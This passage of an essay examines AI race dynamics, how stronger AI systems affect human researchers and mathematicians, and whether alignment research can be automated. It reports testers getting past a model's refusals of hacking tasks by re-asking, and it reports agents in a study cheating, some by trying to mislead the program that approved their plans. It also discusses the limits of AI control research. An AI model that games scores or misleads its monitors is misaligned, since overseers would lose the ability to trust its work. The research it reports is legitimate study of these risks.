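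Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless recommended sharing technology in some circumstances, because it can build trust and so reduce enmity. In their formula, the leader's safety level stays the same if sharing halves both the lead and the enmity. Sharing therefore helps only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. A laboratory whose competitors took its model's answers through fraudulent accounts is unlikely to trust them more as a result.

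The model simplifies the race in several ways, so its percentages are not forecasts. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, though real laboratories adjust for years and can watch each other adjust. Every team also knows exactly how dangerous each level of safety is, whereas real laboratories disagree about this more than about almost anything else. No government in the model can set a minimum level of safety. Precautions in the model always slow a team down, although customers may avoid an AI system that doesn't reliably do what they ask, so some safety work probably helps a company compete. Finally, the first team to finish wins everything, which seems unlikely if others finish a few months later, unless the first powerful AI can stop them.

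Some of these changes would make the race safer and others more dangerous. A team that underestimates the danger, for example, will cut precautions further than the model predicts. The simplest conclusion seems most likely to hold despite these changes, which is that precautions put a team's lead at greater risk when a competitor is close behind.

### What one laboratory can do by stopping

In 2026 people inside and outside the industry called for AI development to slow down. The effect would depend on how many companies took part. In the race between three equal laboratories, if one stops work for a year, the average wait until one of them reaches advanced AI rises from 16 months to about 19, and that laboratory's chance of being first falls from 33% to 20%. If all three stop for a year, the average wait rises by 12 months, and each keeps its one-in-three chance.

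A laboratory that stops alone gives up a lot to gain the world about three months, while an agreement to stop would gain the world a year without any laboratory losing its place in the race. This is a reason for a laboratory to offer to stop if the others do. Stopping alone could still help, though, because three months may be worth having, especially for a bank that is still fixing its software.

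A leader may also achieve more by stopping than the model implies, because followers learn from leaders. Suppose a leader is 12 months from building a dangerous system, and a follower is four months behind. If the leader stops and the follower keeps its pace, the system arrives after 16 months. But the follower may have kept up partly by copying. If it can work only half as fast without a leader to copy, its remaining 16 months of work will take 32, and the leader will have delayed the system by 20 months instead of four.

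This makes it hard for a laboratory to hold two common beliefs at once: that its rivals rely on its models, and that "someone else will build it" anyway. Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends in significant part on what they take from American models. If so, that is a good reason to protect those models, but it also weakens the second belief, because the Chinese laboratories would have progressed more slowly if the American ones had.

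A laboratory can also keep working and publish less. Cottier estimated that OpenAI delayed its GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by nine, both partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thought the delays had probably slowed followers significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much. He suggested that laboratories should examine more carefully whether they are really in a race to publish. If nobody else was within six months of GPT-3, OpenAI could have waited somewhat longer and still published first.

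In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, criticised the assumption that nobody can slow a valuable technology. One of her examples was genetic engineering. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they understood the dangers better. Researchers largely complied until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on rules for resuming the experiments.

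Pausing was easier for the biologists than it would be for AI companies. Their community was fairly small, much of their money came from a few public funders, and the pause lasted less than a year. Nobody had yet built an industry on the technique. But none of them could be sure that everyone else would stop, and anyone who believed that someone else would do the experiments anyway would have had no reason to wait.

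Grace also questioned whether the AI race is worth winning. In an ordinary arms race, the winner gains an advantage, even if everyone would have been better off without the race. But if advanced AI is likely to kill the winner too, a laboratory gains very little by building it first. This argument depends on how dangerous the system would be in the hands of a careful laboratory, and people in the field disagree widely about that.

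### When the stronger colleague works on safety

Much of this changes if Lena and her stronger rival both do safety research. Suppose both are looking for a way to tell whether an AI system is deceiving its users. If he finds one first and publishes it, every laboratory can use it, and Lena is safer. She loses the credit for finding it first, and perhaps a job, but she still gets what she was working for. Her rival also has little reason to hide his method from other laboratories, because a disaster at one of them could harm him too.

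Capabilities research can also benefit everyone, since a new drug helps patients regardless of which company's model found it. But being second is a bigger disadvantage in capabilities research than in safety research. Few people will use a model that is slightly worse than one already on sale at the same price, while a second safety check can be very useful even if it comes from someone less able.

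Suppose the rival's test catches 90 of every 100 dangerous systems and Lena's catches only 70. If their mistakes are unrelated, her weaker test will catch 7 of the 10 systems that his missed, leaving 3 undetected, while a copy of his test would catch none of them. Two tests also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of safe systems, together they flag nearly 10%, and a company in a hurry may start ignoring both.

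An outsider can also ask a question that the developer didn't. In the Nature paper, Guo and colleagues rated R1's safety as moderate on its own, about the same as an earlier OpenAI model's, and as superior with a separate risk control system. But anyone who downloads R1 can run it without that system. A later DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, occasionally refused hacking tasks when AISI tested it, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Kimi K3 didn't refuse at all in the joint British and American tests, according to The Decoder, and helped develop attacks when asked.

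Safety researchers outside the leading AI companies often need those companies' building blocks. AISI notes that some kinds of safety research require access to a model's weights, so a university researcher depends on companies that release them. But once a company has released the weights, it can't monitor who uses them or take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. Releasing weights therefore helps both safety researchers and criminals. Giving them only to approved researchers avoids some of these problems, but someone has to choose those researchers, and a company may not choose its harshest critics.

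It is also hard to keep safety research from speeding up capabilities research. Training AI systems on human judgements, a method Christiano and others developed partly for safety, helped to make ChatGPT popular. DeepSeek used a related method in R1's last stage of training, with one reward for helpful answers and another for harmless ones. That stage raised R1's scores on two tests of user preference by 25% and 17%, and hardly changed its scores in mathematics and programming. So the method made R1 more attractive to users without making it much better at reasoning, but an attractive product brings in money to fund the next model.

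A safety project can still be worth doing if it also makes advanced AI arrive sooner. Suppose advanced AI will arrive in 24 months, but safety researchers need 36 months to prepare, so they are 12 months short. A project that saves them 6 months of work and brings AI forward by 2 reduces the shortfall to 8 months. If the same project brought AI forward by 8 months, the shortfall would grow to 14. A researcher can't measure either effect in advance, and someone who enjoys the work, or whose employer will profit from it, has a reason to be optimistic about both.

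Christiano later argued that training on human judgements had probably not sped up AI development much, because simpler methods would have worked nearly as well. This is the displacement argument, used here to defend a safety researcher. It may well be right, but if others would soon have built an equally useful chatbot without his method, he also can't claim much credit for making chatbots useful. The case for his work then has to rest on what it taught people about controlling AI systems that simpler methods would not have.

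## When the stronger researcher is an AI system

Several of Lena's reasons for carrying on depended on her rival being one person, who might leave her problem alone for years or finish one stage of it and move on. A company with an AI system can run as many copies as its computers allow and set them to work on every problem on a list at once.

In the race for the conjecture, Lena's work saved four months on average. If ten copies of her rival worked independently, their combined rate would be 5 a year, compared with her 0.1. Her chance of being first would fall to 1 in 51, and her work would save about a day and a half on average. Copies of one system probably share many blind spots, so ten of them would add less than ten independent researchers.

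AI systems also keep improving, which weakens the advice to move to a neglected problem. In the earlier example, everyone else on such a problem had a combined rate of 0.05 a year, and Lena saved 13 years and 4 months by joining. Suppose her only competitor is an AI system that starts at 0.05 but doubles its rate every year. Her chance of being first falls from 67% to about 27%, and her work saves less than seven months, even though she is twice as fast as the system on the day she starts.

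A researcher can often benefit from the stronger AI system by paying to use it herself. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro for routine work that would once have taken him weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). But other mathematicians can pay to use the same system, and AI companies don't always offer their best one to customers.

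### Mathematics in 2026

Early in 2026, a high-school student wrote to Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The student feared that AI models would sooner or later "render us useless". Hairer replied that mathematics was quite safe because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea, according to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026).

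In May, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a problem on which Isaac Rajagopal, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had already made progress. The model found and proved a much stronger result in less than an hour. In The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research*, Rajagopal calls the key idea "completely original" as far as he could tell. Gowers thought the work would make a reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis, though it relied heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. That month OpenAI also announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

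On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from a model it had not released. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about one in eleven. OpenAI made this attempt ten months after Tao predicted, in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* in December 2025, that AI systems would sweep through thousands of conjectures within a few years.

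Mathematicians disagreed about how much of OpenAI's claims to believe. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a human who had produced the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal". But OpenAI had computer-checkable versions of only about 300 results, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, and soon had to retract or correct several papers. It also withheld its prompts and the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that until outsiders can use the model, people should treat the claim that one agent solved a problem from a single prompt as unverified.

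A correct proof has the same effect on someone who was working on one of those problems, however much computing it took. The missing details matter more to someone trying to guess which problems will be solved next.

A controlled test from a few weeks earlier would have given such a person the wrong impression. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left hundreds of open questions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 conjectures that looked especially hard and interesting, and gave each of five AI systems one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom warned that these results may substantially understate the systems' mathematical ability, because a system can find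 a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. OpenAI's release accounted for many of them. A mathematician who had picked one of these problems in early September, reassured by the 3%, had about a one-in-four chance of seeing it solved by the end of October. Lena could read her human rival's papers, but a company's unreleased model may be far more capable than any she can test.

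AI proofs can also be building blocks. Within a week of the unit distance result, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. The October papers were less helpful. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a senior colleague of the writer tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Tao had made a similar complaint in September about OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), he says that the problem is solved, but "at the cost of lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed". If Thurston was right that mathematics produces understanding, a proof nobody can follow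 leaves most of the work to other researchers, who will get little of the credit.

Building blocks may also become scarcer if mathematicians stop discussing unfinished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University told reporters that the release had wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians, and that some now feared their own use of AI tools had contributed to the results. Buckmaster has a stake in the matter, since he and a colleague had been working on Navier–Stokes and accuse OpenAI of using their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

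### Research with and without a score

A computer can check a proof, but a lot of research has no such test. Two studies from the summer of 2026 suggest how much this matters. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but they reached nearly opposite results.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each kind, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score was the share of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that the method closed. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it made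 the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human method, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher cost $150.

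The humans had a serious handicap because they couldn't test or revise their ideas. The agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150, and some of those will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and add that stronger researchers at leading laboratories might have done better. Two of the three were also working with Anthropic, which made the agents. Still, no person could try 150 methods in two days, so the handicap partly reflects a real difference between people and machines.

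In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers, with no score attached. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one result got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

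The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computers, ran hundreds of experiments and read the literature, and their first ideas resembled the human authors' own. But they lacked judgement about which ideas to keep. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5. Both tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial data, dropped them too early and never started again, even though their own AI reviewer rejected every draft and they had more than half their money left. An outside AI tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. Neither paper was worth accepting, so the rejections don't show whether their own reviewer was a good judge of research or simply rejected everything.

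Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written both. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A second system, tried on one of the questions, failed in much the same ways. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's ability to do AI research.

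Lena is therefore most at risk of being displaced by AI in work that a program can score, and less so, for now, in deciding what is worth doing. This also changes the advice to help a stronger researcher. Ben was useful to Anna because he ran experiments while she proved theorems, but an agent that can run hundreds of experiments for a few thousand dollars competes with Ben before it competes with Anna.

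### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have faced superhuman programs for a decade, long enough for researchers to measure the effect on their play. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in history, four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He was 36, an age at which many professionals are past their best, so AI may not have been his only reason.

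The professional Go players who kept competing got better. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a superhuman program to compare a player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller difference meant a better move. By this measure, the quality of play changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these became associated with better play.

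People score higher on a measure like this when they play like the program. This matters less than it might seem, because the program beats everyone, so playing more like it usually means winning more often. There was no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but it is hard to think of anything else that would have improved a whole profession's play so suddenly. The records also can't include the games that people like Lee would have played if they had stayed. The program that ended his chance to be the best also gave the remaining professionals something to learn from.

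Even a superhuman program can have weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a top Go program in 14 games out of 15. He played without a computer's help, using a trick that researchers had found by training a second program to look for flaws in the first. A weaker researcher may likewise find an error that a stronger system makes repeatedly, especially with another system's help.

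The way Go players learned probably carries over to research, since mathematicians also learn from worked examples. But a Go program can evaluate any position a student enters, as often as she likes, whereas she can't learn from a published proof whether her own half-finished attempt was promising. An AI tutor with good enough judgement might be able to assess the attempt.

The larger difference is that a game of Go uses nothing up. A perfect game between two programs leaves the next tournament as open as before, and the organisers can exclude programs. But once an AI system proves a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it, and journals can't reopen the problem by accepting only human work. People also watch Go partly because humans are playing, whereas a patient who needs a drug doesn't mind who discovered it. The Go record is good evidence that people can become more skilled alongside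 a stronger machine, but it is very little evidence about whether their results will still be needed.

### What young mathematicians say

Three MIT mathematicians surveyed early-career mathematicians about AI. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports 268 replies, about 85% from graduate students and the rest from postdoctoral researchers. Of those who answered the question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay over the previous couple of months. The Vietnamese news site VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề* reports that 76% felt less motivated to do research. It also gives a figure close to 76%, rather than 69.9%, for leaving academic mathematics, so its motivation figure may be slightly off too.

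Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check. It spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. But nearly all the replies came in before OpenAI's October release, so the mood may have worsened since.

The written answers describe several kinds of discouragement. One person found it difficult to do research or go to seminars "when it feels like none of the individual work will matter". Another didn't enjoy mathematics that relies on AI as much as possible, and would rather leave than compete that way. A third worried about posts, and imagined an administrator choosing between 2,000 for a professor's AI use and 40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher. A shortage of posts caused much of the harm after the Soviet mathematicians arrived, and this respondent fears that AI will have the same effect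 even though it doesn't need a post.

One respondent's first paper came about because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. An AI system could now do them easily, but the respondent learned a great deal from the work and gained a mentor. If professors give all such tasks to machines, students may lose the problems they used to practise on. Go players never had this difficulty, because they can always play another game.

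Established mathematicians seem less troubled, though still affected. Gowers said it felt strange and "not particularly pleasant" when a model solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in July, many of whom were optimistic about their own work. Those conversations took place before the autumn's results. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal at the congress, was pessimistic about the profession and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

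### Waiting for better tools

A researcher who expects much better tools next year might put the work off until then. Andrew Kennedy (2006) studied this choice in *Interstellar Travel: The Wait Calculation and the Incentive Trap of Progress*, using the example of a voyage to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. If ships keep getting faster, a later crew may overtake one that leaves early, but a crew that waits too long also arrives late. A departure date between these extremes gives the earliest arrival, and Kennedy argued that nobody should wait beyond it for fear of being overtaken.

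Suppose Lena has a project that would take 36 months with today's tools, and that tools double her working speed every 12 months. If she waits *w* months and then keeps the tools she started with, she finishes at month

*w* + 36 / 2^(*w*/12)

At first, each month of waiting shortens the project by about two months, so she finishes sooner by waiting. The reduction shrinks as she waits, and after 12.7 months, another month of waiting shortens the project by only one month. If she starts then, the project takes 17.3 months, and she finishes at month 30 instead of month 36.

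If she can change tools as she goes, the answer reverses. Starting now, she does 17.3 months' worth of work in the first year, and the remaining 18.7 months' worth takes another seven and a half months.

| | Keeps the tools she started with | Always uses the latest tools |
|---|---|---|
| Starts now | Month 36 | Month 19.5 |
| Waits 12.7 months | Month 30 | Month 24.7 |

Waiting to start lets you finish sooner only when early work can't use later tools. Examples are a spaceship that nobody can refit on the way and a medical trial that has to treat every patient the same way for three years. Most research can adopt new tools partway through. Lena can test a half-finished proof with a program released that morning, and she can use what she learned in the first year to decide what to ask it.

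Even in the inflexible case, waiting only helps with long projects. If tools double her speed every year, she should start at once on anything that would take less than 17.3 months. If the doubling turned out to take two years and she had waited 12.7 months, she would finish at month 37.6, later than if she had started at once.

The table compares finishing dates, but a researcher may care more about effort. If Lena always uses the latest tools, waiting delays her finish by about five months but cuts her work from 19.5 months to 12. She might reasonably wait if she has something else worth doing in the meantime and nobody urgently needs the result.

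Others hurry because they want the work to be their own. Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős's problems alongside a day job, told Quanta Magazine that in 2025 he was still better at mathematics than AI but didn't know how long that would last. He thought that if he wanted to finish his projects, "and I want them to be mine", he had to do it then.

### Leaving safety research to future systems

Safety researchers face the same choice, with more at stake. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would try to build an automated alignment researcher, alignment being the work of making AI systems do what people intend. If such systems will soon do this work better than people, a human safety researcher may wonder what her own work would add.

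*The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2014), compares earlier and later work on existential risks, which are risks that threaten humanity's whole future. People working shortly before a danger arrives can see more clearly what it is. Earlier work is better for changing the course of a field before it becomes hard to change, for improving one's own abilities, and for attracting and training other people. For example, someone who spends this year training two researchers, who will each then work for a year, has exchanged one year of labour for two.

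On this reasoning, Lena should leave future systems the narrow questions they will answer in an afternoon, and work now on whatever will make those systems' work more useful. Chen and colleagues' agents depended on such work, because they could improve a model's honesty only after people had built tests that measured it. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the results.

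The wait calculation gives another reason to start early. In an earlier example, advanced AI would arrive in 24 months and safety researchers needed 36 to prepare. If tools double the researchers' speed every year, starting now lets them finish at month 19.5, while waiting 12.7 months for better tools makes them finish about three weeks after the AI arrives.

But the same tools will probably help the people building advanced AI. If their speed doubles every year too, work that would take them 24 months at today's speed will take only 15, and the safety researchers will be late even if they start today. Worse, Chen and colleagues fear that safety will improve more slowly than capabilities, because it is easier to measure whether a system can do a task than whether it will behave well over days of unsupervised work.

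People also have to check the results. Suppose this checking makes up 12 of the 36 months of safety work, and no tool speeds it up. With automated researchers, the other 24 months of work take 15, so the checking ends at month 27, too late even if advanced AI still takes 24 months. Making the automated researchers faster would help less and less, since the checking alone takes a year.

Optimists reply that checking a result is often easier than discovering it, and that AI systems can help with the checking. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) was cautiously hopeful in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* He thought experimental work would be easier to evaluate than conceptual work, and that progress on experimental work could help people trust AI systems with conceptual work. The agents' success on problems with clear scores supports his first claim.

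John Wentworth, an independent safety researcher, is more doubtful. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argued that the most likely way to fail is that early AI systems produce safety work that looks good but is wrong, and the laboratories accept it. This can happen without any system deceiving anyone. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), whom Chen and colleagues cite, make the related argument that, on tasks that are hard to supervise, flawed human judgement lets an automated researcher's errors pass.

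Even in an easy case, Chen and colleagues caught deliberate cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent tried to resubmit the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the 39 became a winning method. However, the cheating monitor relied on the same model as the agents, and nobody knows how many cases it missed.

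Anyone who will check an automated researcher's work in 2028 needs to understand the subject by then. Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity suggests that they will learn it mainly by doing research themselves, including research that a machine could soon do faster. If most young researchers leave because their results no longer seem to matter, fewer people will be able to tell whether the machines' results are right.
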